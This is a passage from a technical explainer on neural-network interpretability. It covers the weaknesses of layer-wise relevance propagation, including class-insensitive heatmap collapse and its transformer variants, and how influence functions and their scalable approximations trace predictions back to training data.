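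Even without moving roots, the small network leaves a lot of freedom. Any point (r, r) with r ≥ 0 is a valid root for h1, and any point (q, −q) with q ≥ 0 is a valid root for h2. The Taylor terms then add up to these scores:

- x1: 4 − r − q
- x2: r + q

The scores always add up to 4, and no root crosses the edge of the region, but x2 can get any score from 0 upwards. The four rules derived earlier are special cases, which give x2 scores of 2, 0, 1 and 1.5.

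Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice of root by considering only possible inputs, but that condition doesn't determine a single root. Their 2019 overview of the method advises users to ask people what kind of explanation they understand best. This is sensible advice for designing a heatmap, but it implies that the mathematics doesn't determine which root to use. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function would remove the linear regions and let roots lie anywhere, but each further layer would then introduce higher derivatives, and nobody knows how long chains of them behave.

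Later work accepts at least part of this criticism. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) starts from the finding that roots can fall outside the region where the network is linear, and looks for better ways to choose them. I know of no derivation of the commonly used rules that would make testing unnecessary.

### Why heatmaps can ignore the last layers

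In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and redraws the heatmap after each step. The network's answers become meaningless as soon as the last layer is random, so a heatmap that explains them should change. Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation failed the test.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found that many more methods fail and explained why. These methods include deep Taylor decomposition and the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 (the z⁺ rule).

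Under the z⁺ rule, one can write each layer's division of relevance as a matrix. Each column belongs to a neuron in the upper layer and lists the shares it passes down, so its entries are never negative and add up to 1. Several layers in a row amount to multiplying their matrices. Take a toy network with two classes and two pixels, in which every layer has the matrix

| | From upper neuron 1 | From upper neuron 2 |
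|---|---|---|
| To lower neuron 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| To lower neuron 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

To explain "cat", start with a relevance of 1 on the first output neuron. To explain "dog", start with 1 on the second. The two pixels then get these scores:

| Number of layers | Heatmap for "cat" | Heatmap for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 3 | (0.688, 0.312) | (0.624, 0.376) |
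| 6 | (0.668, 0.332) | (0.664, 0.336) |

With one layer, the heatmap for "dog" favours the second pixel. With two layers it favours the first, and with six the two heatmaps are almost the same. By then the columns of the matrix product are nearly identical, so the product is close to rank one. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same heatmap, and software usually removes the remaining difference in scale by rescaling heatmaps before displaying them.

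Sixt and colleagues prove this for long products of non-negative matrices, under mild conditions. The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone, and each further multiplication mixes them with non-negative weights, so the cone can only get narrower. In their simulations it narrowed exponentially fast. The conditions hold for layers in which every neuron takes input from all the neurons below. Convolutional layers mix only neighbouring positions, so the narrowing is slower across the image as a whole.

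Montavon and colleagues wanted heatmaps to have two properties, one of which was non-negative scores. The theorem shows the drawback of such scores in a deep network, which a test with one or two hidden layers might not have revealed.

The experiments used 200 images for each of three networks: a six-layer network for small photographs, VGG-16, and the 50-layer ResNet-50. In one test, Sixt and colleagues drew a heatmap for the correct class and another for a random class, then measured their similarity, with 1 meaning identical. The collapsing methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the VGG-16 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differed by 0.000371 after rescaling.

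They also assigned two sets of random relevance values to the last layer and propagated each back through the network. For nearly every method, the two results pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means that two lists of numbers are proportional). With α = 1 and β = 0, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 allows negative relevance, but the results still converged. Larger values of α and β can prevent this but make the heatmaps noisy.

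The basic rule did not collapse, since it is equivalent to gradient × input in networks of this kind. DeepLIFT did not collapse either. It lets positive and negative relevance affect each other as they pass back through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues prevented this interaction, DeepLIFT collapsed too, which is good evidence that they identified the right cause.

Few people had noticed this flaw, partly because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, the usual image datasets have one main object per picture, so a heatmap that marks the object looks right for whatever class one asks about. It's also easy to blame an odd heatmap on the network rather than the explanation method. In some applications, the flaw may do little harm. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local features predict the disease, and there is little evidence of anything else that a heatmap could confuse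 with it.

### Trading class sensitivity against noise

Negative relevance keeps the heatmaps for different classes distinct, but it can make the scores too large. Suppose each layer of the toy network has columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), each of which also adds up to 1. After three layers, the heatmap for "cat" is (4.5, −3.5) and the one for "dog" is (−3.5, 4.5). These scores are several times larger than the output they explain, and they keep growing with depth.

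Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), who include two of the original developers of relevance propagation, treat this as a trade-off between stability and sensitivity to the class in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*. They acknowledge the collapse that Sixt and colleagues found. They make the heatmap for each class a column of one matrix and calculate the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. The largest singular value limits how large the scores can get, and if all the others are zero, every class gets the same heatmap.

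For the gamma rule, they derive a limit on the amplification:

(sum of absolute scores) / (sum of absolute outputs) ≤ product over all layers of [1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)],

where c is the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions at any neuron in the layer. If c is 0.5 in each of ten layers, the scores can grow by a factor of up to 59,049 with γ = 0, about 165 with γ = 1, and 2.5 with γ = 10. So a moderate γ already removes most of the potential for noise. Raising it much further brings the rule close to z⁺, where the collapse occurs.

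Maess and colleagues suggest finding an intermediate γ using a score they propose, which is the combined size of all the singular values divided by the largest. On VGG-16 and an 11-layer digit classifier, they found that common tests of heatmap quality capture this trade-off only partly. Tuning γ is a practical remedy, but it means the right rule depends on the network.

### Composite rules and the case against randomisation tests

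Defenders of relevance propagation often argue that it doesn't require the z⁺ rule in every layer. Composite rules, like the one used for tissue images, apply an alpha-beta rule only in the convolutional layers, and the heatmap then changes with the class.

Sixt and colleagues tested this and found that it only partly fixes the problem. On VGG-16, randomising the weights changed the heatmaps mainly by strengthening some areas and weakening others. The collapse starts again as soon as relevance enters the convolutional layers. If the last of these has an 8 by 8 grid of positions, the choice of class can strengthen or weaken each of 64 areas but has little effect on the pattern within an area. That may be enough to find the cat in a picture of a cat and a dog, but not to find out which details of the cat mattered.

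On ResNet-50 the composite rule helped even less. This network averages over all positions just before its last layer, so every position starts with the same relevance vector, and the convolutional layers on the way back to the input then mix most of the image. Other remedies subtract the heatmap for the competing classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. This highlights the differences between the two, but Sixt and colleagues note that the underlying collapse remains.

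Binder and colleagues, a group that includes several of the method's developers, objected to the randomisation test in 2023. They argue that uninformative heatmaps can pass it easily. For example, a program that returned new random noise every time would do very well, because its heatmaps would always change. They also argue that a good heatmap shouldn't change completely. Randomising the top layers leaves the activations below them unchanged, and a neuron with a large activation will probably still contribute a lot to the new, random output. They conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods.

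Both points seem right, and they give good reason not to prefer one heatmap over another just because it changes more. But they don't undermine the comparison between classes, where the network and all its activations stay the same and only the class being explained changes. They also don't affect the theorem about non-negative matrices.

### Pictures with known answers

For photographs, nobody knows for certain which pixels a network ought to use. Arras and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem with CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The program that draws each scene also records which pixels belong to the object the question is about. Arras and colleagues found that the α = 1, β = 0 rule was particularly good at assigning relevance to the right objects, and suggested that the collapse might matter only in networks with very many layers.

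Sixt and Landgraf tried to reproduce this result. They trained the same type of network, which reached 93.47% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for Arras and colleagues. For each of 1,000 cases, they drew three heatmaps: one for the correct answer, one for a wrong answer of the same kind (such as "sphere" instead of "cube"), and one for the correct answer with a different question. The heatmaps marked the right objects. Changing the question moved the relevance to other parts of the scene, but changing the answer made no visible difference.

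They attribute this to how the network combines its inputs. It forms all 4,096 pairs of the image's 64 positions and attaches a summary of the question to each pair. The image and question parts are trained together, so positions that match the question get larger activations, and the z⁺ rule passes more relevance back through larger activations. The heatmap therefore contains information about the question even if the last layers don't affect the heatmap.

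Some similarity between the heatmaps for different answers is reasonable. If the question is what shape the red object is, the evidence for "cube" and for "sphere" must come from the same object. But one would expect at least the details to differ, and they didn't. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the heatmap would not change to reflect it if someone altered the final layers so that the network called cubes spheres. I take the benchmark result as good evidence that the heatmap locates the object the question is about, but not as evidence that it explains the answer.

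Similar tests for language models call for the same caution. Lee and Millan Arias report that the token their software scored highest was correct for 93.7% of RoBERTa-large's answers and 95.06% of Flan-T5-large's. The questions came from SQuAD, where the answers are passages of the accompanying text. An explanation in this task must locate the answer, but a method could do that without showing what led the model to it.

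### Relevance and input removal in transformers

The usual rules for language models let negative relevance through, so the theorem about non-negative matrices does not apply to them, but they have other weak points. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared relevance scores with input removal, which hides one token at a time and measures the change in the model's logit. The two methods agree for a purely linear model without biases if removal means setting a feature to zero. They differ a little in the small network, where removing x1 lowers the output from 4 to 1 and removing x2 leaves it at 4. Input removal therefore gives (3, 0), while the basic rule gives (4, 0).

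The first weak point is AttnLRP's rule for products, which gives each of two factors half of the relevance. Consider the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. A network can compute it in two ways:

| | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Input removal, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Shapley values with baseline 0, either way | 8 | 8 | 8 |

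The relevance scores depend on how the network's computation is bracketed. You et al. call this a violation of implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. As with Deep SHAP, correct shares at each step don't combine into the Shapley values of the whole network.

You et al. tested whether this matters in practice. They built two versions of a small attention network without softmax, differing only in the order of the matrix multiplications, and trained them with shared weights to read digits, reaching 85% accuracy. The AttnLRP scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. Their correlations with input removal were 0.07 and −0.07, so in this network the scores were almost unrelated to the effect of removing a pixel. Integrated gradients passed the invariance test by giving both versions the same scores, but those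 scores had a correlation of −0.37 with input removal, so passing the test does not guarantee a good match.

They argue that the second weak point is the rule for softmax, which uses the slopes at the actual input. If several attention scores are large but similar, the weights are nearly equal, and the slopes can make each token look unimportant even when removing one would have a large effect.

To test this, they used BERT, a 12-layer transformer, on single sentences from film reviews (SST) and on full reviews (IMDB). They compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which does not propagate relevance through the softmax. The table also gives the gap between the results of removing tokens in the two orders, as in the tests by Achtibat and colleagues, and a larger gap is better.

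| | SST: correlation with input removal | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation with input removal | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Input removal | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

Skipping softmax more than doubled the correlation on single sentences but made almost no difference on full reviews. You et al. suggest that this is because words in long texts overlap more in what they contribute. They also switched the rule in one layer at a time, and on SST the match improved most around layers 6 and 10. AttnLRP's rule could be better in the early layers.

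The last row of the table complicates the comparison. On IMDB, ranking tokens by input removal gives less than half the gap of either relevance method. This would make sense if reviews are repetitive. Removing one of ten words of praise may change nothing, so each word gets a score near zero, even though removing all ten would change the prediction. A low correlation with input removal can therefore mean either that the relevance scores are wrong or that they capture something single removals miss. You et al. also note that hiding tokens gives the model unusual inputs.

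Their experiment also doesn't fully isolate softmax, because CP-LRP changes the rule for products too. They propose treating a larger block of the attention layer as a single step, which could reduce both errors, but they have not tested this. Achtibat and colleagues had earlier found that AttnLRP clearly beat CP-LRP, but on a different model, LLaMA 2, and using only the gap test. I would not generalise from BERT to current language models in favour of either method.

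An experiment on a newer model makes the softmax rule look less harmful. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) use a related method that passes a vector for the predicted token back through the network. They use AttnLRP's softmax expansion, knowing that it breaks completeness, because they found simpler alternatives unstable. But they also adjust the weights given to the queries, keys and values.

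Jantsch and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by blanking out either the tokens with the highest scores or all the others, then measuring how probable the correct next token remained. On SQuAD, the measure was 17.73 after blanking the top tokens and 92.51 when only the top tokens were left. Random scores gave 50.64 and 52.39, and gradient × input gave 34.07 and 63.22. On film reviews, the method gave 69.34 and 99.51, against 84.44 and 85.93 for random scores. A method that uses the softmax expansion can evidently find important tokens. But the comparison did not include AttnLRP or CP-LRP, so it doesn't show which of those two is more faithful on a model of this size.

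## How do influence functions trace a prediction back to training examples?

Influence functions estimate how a trained network's parameters (its weights and biases), and therefore its predictions, would change if one training example had counted slightly more during training. Shapley values and relevance propagation instead keep the parameters fixed.

### Giving one example slightly more weight

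Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the network has parameters θ, and let J(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples. Suppose training ends at the parameters θ* where J is lowest. The gradient of J is zero there, since otherwise a small step against the gradient would lower J further.

Now give one training example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε·L(z, θ). The best parameters shift to θ* + Δ, and the gradient of the new total must be zero at that point:

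∇J(θ* + Δ) + ε·∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0.

If Δ is small, a first-order Taylor expansion turns the first term into H·Δ, where H is the Hessian of J, because ∇J(θ*) is zero. In the second term one can replace θ* + Δ with θ*, since the error is of the order of ε times Δ, a product of two small numbers. That leaves H·Δ + ε·∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and so

Δ = −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*).

A shift of Δ changes the loss on a test example by approximately ∇L(test, θ*)·Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on the test loss:

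I(z, test) = −∇L(test, θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*).

To explain a logit or another output instead of the loss, one replaces the test-loss gradient with the gradient of that output. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is −I(z, test)/n. Koh and Liang describe the calculation geometrically as approximating the training loss near θ* by a quadratic bowl, tilting the bowl slightly, and moving to its new lowest point.

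### What the three factors do

The training gradient, ∇L(z), measures how sensitive the example's loss is to each parameter. It is zero for an example that the model already fits perfectly, and large for outliers. The test gradient measures how sensitive the prediction being explained is to each parameter. An example with a large training gradient can still have no influence if its loss is sensitive only to parameters that don't affect this prediction.

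The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts a training example's gradient into a change in the parameters. If a model has two parameters, and the training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first and 0.1 along the second, H⁻¹ turns a gradient of (1, 1) into (0.25, 10). The second parameter moves 40 times as far as the first because moving it hardly raises the loss on the other examples. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

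"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" tests whether the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, is needed, using a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative. When H⁻¹ was included, many of the training 7s were found to hurt.

Under this formula, helpful examples have negative scores. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) drops the minus sign, so helpful examples have positive scores. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) keeps the minus sign but measures the log-probability of the model's answer instead of the loss, which also makes the scores of helpful examples positive. On that paper's scale, a score of 1 means that one more copy of the example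 would multiply the probability of the whole answer by e, about 2.7.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026) point out in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* that the "most influential" examples can be either those with the largest scores, ignoring sign, or those that most support the model's answer. The first ranking can include examples that pushed the model away from its answer.

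### A line through three points

Fitting the model y = θx to the points (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) with the loss ½(y − θx)² gives a best θ of 7/6, which is the sum of x·y divided by the sum of x². The prediction at x = 3 is therefore 3.5.

Influence functions can estimate what the model would predict at x = 3 without the training point (1, 2). The model predicts 7/6 at x = 1, which is 5/6 too low, and the training gradient is −5/6. The Hessian is the average of x², which is 2. Each unit of extra weight on the point therefore changes θ by −½ × (−5/6) = 5/12 and the prediction at x = 3 by three times as much, 1.25. Removing the point changes its weight by ε = −1/3, so the estimated change in the prediction is −0.42 and the new prediction is 3.08. Refitting the line to the two remaining points gives exactly 3.

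| Removed point | Estimated prediction at x = 3 | Prediction after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.58 | 3.60 |
| (1, 2) | 3.08 | 3.00 |
| (2, 2) | 3.83 | 4.50 |

The estimates are too small because the derivative is accurate only near the point's full weight. With extra weight ε on (1, 2), the exact solution is θ = (7/3 + 2ε)/(2 + ε). The derivative of θ with respect to ε is 5/12 at ε = 0 but rises to 3/5 when the point is fully removed. It rises because the Hessian of 2 includes a contribution from (1, 2), and removing the point lowers the Hessian, which makes θ more sensitive to changes in weight.

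For least squares, the exact change is the estimated change divided by 1 minus the point's leverage, which in this model is its share of the sum of x². The leverage of (1, 2) is 1/6, so its estimate is a little too small. The leverage of (2, 2) is 2/3, so the true change is three times the estimate. As a result, (1, 2) has the largest estimated effect, but refitting the model shows that (2, 2) has the largest actual effect. In a large dataset, a single point usually has little leverage. With 100 copies of each point, the estimate for removing one copy of (2, 2) would be less than 1% too small.

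Measuring the loss instead of the prediction adds another approximation, because the squared error is a curved function of the prediction and the formula replaces this curve with its tangent line. If the true value at x = 3 is 4, the influence of (1, 2) on the test loss is −0.625, so the point is helpful. The formula estimates that removing it raises the loss from 0.125 to 0.33, but the loss actually rises to 0.5. If the true value is 3, the influence is +0.625 and the same point is harmful. The estimated loss after removal is then −0.08, which is impossible for a squared error, and the actual loss is 0.

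The three estimated changes, 0.08, −0.42 and 0.33, add up to roughly zero. At an exact minimum the sum is always zero, because the training gradients cancel. Since influence scores add up to zero whatever the prediction is, they can't have the completeness property of Shapley values.

### From regression diagnostics to neural networks

Dividing by 1 minus the leverage is an old technique in regression. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) used it to calculate the exact effect of deleting each point using only a single fit. Refitting the model without each point in turn would take n + 1 fits, including the original. Cook's measure of influence combines a point's leverage with its distance from the fitted line. In employment data for 1947 to 1962, the most influential year was 1951, although it had neither the largest standardised error nor the highest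 leverage. Cook notes that 1951 was also the first full year of the Korean War.

Hampel had already studied the derivative version for estimators in general. *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) extended the approach from single points to groups. Koh and Liang took the formula for upweighting from a later book by Cook and Weisberg.

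Much of this early work used tiny datasets (Koh and Liang mention one with 24 observations and ten parameters), for which exact answers could be computed. Koh and Liang added a way to compute the formula for models with far more parameters, and evidence that it could still be useful when its assumptions failed.

### Why large networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the change in the parameters is small, and that the Hessian H is positive definite, meaning that the training loss curves upwards in every direction. The minimum is then unique and H has an inverse. The derivation also assumes that the loss has second derivatives, which a ReLU lacks at its kink.

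Developers rarely train a large network all the way to a minimum, because it would cost too much and stopping early helps to prevent overfitting. The gradient of the training loss is then not zero, so the term that the derivation dropped remains. The loss may also curve downwards in some directions. If the curvature along a parameter is −0.1, the inverse is −10, and the formula moves that parameter the wrong way.

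The best parameters of a large network are not unique, because many of its parameters can compensate for one another. Suppose the regression model were y = a·b·x instead of y = θx. Any a and b with a·b = 7/6 fit the three points equally well, so the loss has no curvature in one direction and H has no inverse. There is then no single answer to where the best parameters would move, although there is still one to how the prediction would change.

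The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. In the a·b model with a = b and λ = 0.1, the formula works again and gives a change of −0.41 in the prediction at x = 3 when (1, 2) is removed, close to the −0.42 from the model with a single θ. A little damping does no harm here, but λ has to be chosen. In each layer, Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average curvature.

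Most recent work also replaces the Hessian H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is computed by treating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and keeping only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the usual losses this curvature is never negative, so any positive damping makes the matrix invertible.

With these changes, the formula no longer approximates retraining without an example. Grosse and colleagues adopt Bae and colleagues' interpretation, in which the formula approximates continuing to train from the final parameters with extra weight on the example and a penalty on changes to the parameters or to the outputs for the training data. This experiment makes sense for a half-trained network with many equivalent solutions. It also stays closer to the final parameters than retraining does, and Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations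 that happen during training.

### Iterative solvers

Forming and inverting the Hessian H takes on the order of n·p² + p³ operations for n training examples and p parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries.

Koh and Liang avoid forming the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. They first compute the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient, which is a list of p numbers, and then take the dot product of that list with each training gradient. The first step needs only products of H with vectors, each of which takes about as long to compute as a gradient.

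One way to get from these products to the inverse is the conjugate gradient method, which turns the inversion into a minimisation problem. But each step goes through the whole training set. Koh and Liang found it faster to use a method known as LiSSA, which builds up the answer from random samples of the data:

r(new) = v + (I − α·H) · r(old),

where v is the test gradient, I is the identity matrix and α is a scaling factor. The final r, multiplied by α, approximates H⁻¹·v.

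In the regression example, H is 2, so with v = 1 the answer should be 0.5. Without scaling, r alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges. With α = 0.25, r takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 and approaches 2. Multiplying this limit by α gives 0.5.

Progress is slow in flat directions. If α times the curvature is 0.01, a hundred steps cover 64% of the distance. A large network has both steep and flat directions, and α must be small enough for the steepest. Grosse and colleagues report that accurate results often take thousands of steps as a result. The procedure must be repeated for each prediction one wants to explain.

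### EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues instead approximate the curvature once, in a form that is easy to invert. They use EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which an earlier group developed.

EK-FAC relies on the structure of a layer's gradient. For a single input, the gradient for the weight between input neuron i and output neuron j is the activation of i times the loss gradient arriving at j. Each entry of the layer's curvature matrix is therefore an average of products of two activations and two arriving gradients. K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC builds, assumes that the activations and the arriving gradients vary independently. It can therefore average the products of activations in one matrix and the products of gradients in another, and combine the two with a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the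 other.

The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so K-FAC only has to invert the two smaller matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Its full curvature matrix would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two smaller matrices have 16.8 million each. K-FAC also ignores any curvature that links different layers.

K-FAC's assumption that activations and gradients are independent can be badly off. Suppose a layer has one weight, and the activation and the backpropagated gradient are both 1 for half of the inputs and both 3 for the rest. The average square of each is 5, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 5 × 5 = 25. The true average of the squared product is (1 + 81)/2 = 41. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each of them from actual gradients, so here it would use 41.

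Most of EK-FAC's computation comes before scoring, when it is fitted to the model. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), fitting it to a small model took about 1.2 hours, and scoring then took seconds. Arnoldi iteration, a rival method, gave poor estimates in the same paper and needed roughly 120 times the computation for each pair of examples. EK-FAC stores three numbers per weight for a square layer, and a little over five for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs. Sindlinger and colleagues skip the eigenvalue correction because it requires another pass over the data and, in their experience, did not clearly improve the results.

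The up-front work may not be worthwhile when only a few predictions need explaining. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian by sampling many slightly different versions of the parameters and measuring how the losses on two examples vary together. With 18 queries and 400 training sequences, this method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models tested.

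### The cost of the training gradients

Even with an efficient approximation of the inverse Hessian, searching the whole training set requires a gradient for every example in it. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing these gradients would cost as much as the original training, or millions of dollars, and that one would have to repeat the computation for each query.

They tried two ways around this. One was to score only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This is fast, but it excludes any example that influenced the model without sharing the query's vocabulary. The other was to handle many queries in one pass. They compressed each query's gradient matrices so that hundreds fitted in memory, then computed each training gradient once and compared it with all of them. The compression hardly changed the scores.

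A later query still requires a new pass. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoid this with TrackStar, which compresses the training gradients instead and keeps them. It processes the gradient of each example, whether from training or from a query, in four steps:

1. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the optimiser has already recorded during training. This is a crude correction for curvature, one parameter at a time.
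2. Multiply by a random matrix to compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers. Random projections roughly preserve dot products.
3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R records how the compressed gradients vary together. Both gradients get this factor, so their dot product contains R⁻¹, which stands in for the inverse Hessian.
4. Rescale the result to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the two processed gradients. Chang and colleagues also mix gradients from the queries into R. Without this, the top results tended to be passages that merely resembled the question's template.

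The last step keeps examples with unusually large gradients from appearing at the top of every list, but the resulting score is a similarity between −1 and 1 and no longer estimates a change in loss. In the regression example, which has one parameter, every point would score 1 or −1.

TrackStar needs one gradient per training example, one pass to calculate R, and a lot of disk space. Storing 65,536 numbers for each of the 365 million passages in Chang and colleagues' corpus takes about 48 terabytes at two bytes per number. Reading the gradients back becomes the slow part. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, found that loading stored gradients took 96% of the query time for an earlier compression method. They store each layer's compressed gradient, which is a matrix, as a column times a row, so a 64 by 64 matrix shrinks from 4,096 numbers to 128. They also keep only the strongest directions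 of curvature. In a test with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, the two changes cut the time from 211 seconds to 7. Both add error, but the space they save allows larger projections, which improve the scores.

### Leaving curvature out

The approach that needs the least computation replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which makes the score the dot product of the two gradients. Researchers call this gradient similarity, and often rescale the gradients first. In a model with one parameter, like the regression, the replacement only changes the units of the scores, because H is a single number. With more parameters, it can change the ranking of the training examples and even the sign of a score.

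Take the model with curvatures 4 and 0.1 again, and a test gradient of (2, 0.1). These are the scores for two training examples, without the minus sign, so that positive means helpful:

| | Example A, gradient (1, 1) | Example B, gradient (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse Hessian | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Damped, λ = 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Gradient dot product | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The dot product makes B look almost as helpful as A, though B is harmful. B's harm comes through the second parameter, which moves a long way because the loss is flat there, and the dot product doesn't account for that flatness. Damping partly accounts for curvature, but as λ grows, the damped scores become proportional to the dot product. In Grosse and colleagues' tests, the dot product was a worse match than EK-FAC for the experiment that the damped formula approximates.

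TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up gradient dot products over checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. A step of gradient descent on a training example moves the parameters against that example's gradient, and to first order this lowers the test loss in proportion to the dot product of that gradient and the test example's gradient. Adding up these changes estimates how much the training example lowered the test loss during training. TracIn needs neither a model at a minimum of the loss nor an inverse Hessian. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, count it among the methods that follow the training run, most of which use more of the run's history than TracIn does. The computation grows with the number of checkpoints, since every example needs a new gradient at each.

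TracIn and influence functions can differ on whether a training example helped a prediction. Suppose training on the three regression points starts at θ = 0, and the true value at x = 3 is 4. At the start, a gradient step on any of the three points would raise θ, and (2, 2) would raise it the most, with a dot product of 48. By the end, θ is slightly too high for (2, 2), and its dot product is −1. With only these two checkpoints, equally weighted, TracIn gives (2, 2) a score of +47, the highest of the three. The influence function uses only the final θ, so it gives the point a harmful score. Both calculations are correct, because (2, 2) contributed the most to raising θ from zero, but a little extra weight on it now would make the prediction worse.

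### How far the methods have scaled

Before 2023, the largest models analyzed with influence functions were image transformers with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. For most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, only a fraction of the training data. They calculated influence only through the blocks between the attention layers and treated all other parameters as fixed.

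Chang and colleagues then covered an entire pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens, with thousands of queries, but for a model with 8 billion parameters. In 2026, Li and colleagues reached 70 billion parameters, with 3.8 million examples from the later fine-tuning stage. The software library *dattri-LLM* (2026) has run gradient dot products, K-FAC and EK-FAC in a speed and memory benchmark on models of up to 110 billion parameters, though with only 512 training sequences per run.

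The largest model and the largest dataset were studied in different experiments. Many studies still score only a sample of the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues, for instance, searched for influential sentences in a sample of about five million, even though their models were small. An example outside the sample gets no score, even if it strongly influenced the prediction.

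## Do influence functions find the training examples that matter?

Koh and Liang tested their formula against the retraining it is meant to replace. They trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of digits, picked a test image that the model got wrong, and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn, and the actual change in test loss closely matched the estimate.

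Logistic regression is an easy case, since its loss has a single minimum. Koh and Liang also tried a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which was still improving slowly after 500,000 training steps, so the influence estimates needed damping. For the 100 most influential training images, the estimated and actual changes in loss on a test image when each was removed had a correlation of 0.86. However, they retrained by continuing from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps, which is an easier test than starting from random ones.

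In another test, Koh and Liang caused the model's errors themselves, so they knew which training examples were responsible. The model was a logistic regression that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, so that three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Koh and Liang couldn't see the problem from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

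### Poor matches in larger networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) investigated when influence estimates stop matching the results of retraining. They began with networks trained to classify iris flowers, which were small enough that the Hessian could be inverted exactly. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared the estimates with the results of retraining for the top sixth of the training flowers.

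With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian could be inverted only with damping, and the correlation fell to 0.508. Widening a network from 8 to 50 neurons per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. These retraining runs started from the trained parameters, so a new random start can't explain the drops.

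Basu and colleagues also found that the accuracy of influence estimates varied a lot between test examples. On ImageNet photographs, even retraining gave noisy results, so they had no reliable standard of comparison. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the earlier experiments because they thought the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

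### Five reasons for the mismatch

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the gap between an influence estimate and the result of retraining from scratch into five parts.

- **Warm-start gap:** influence functions describe a small move away from the trained parameters, while retraining starts from random ones and may end somewhere else.
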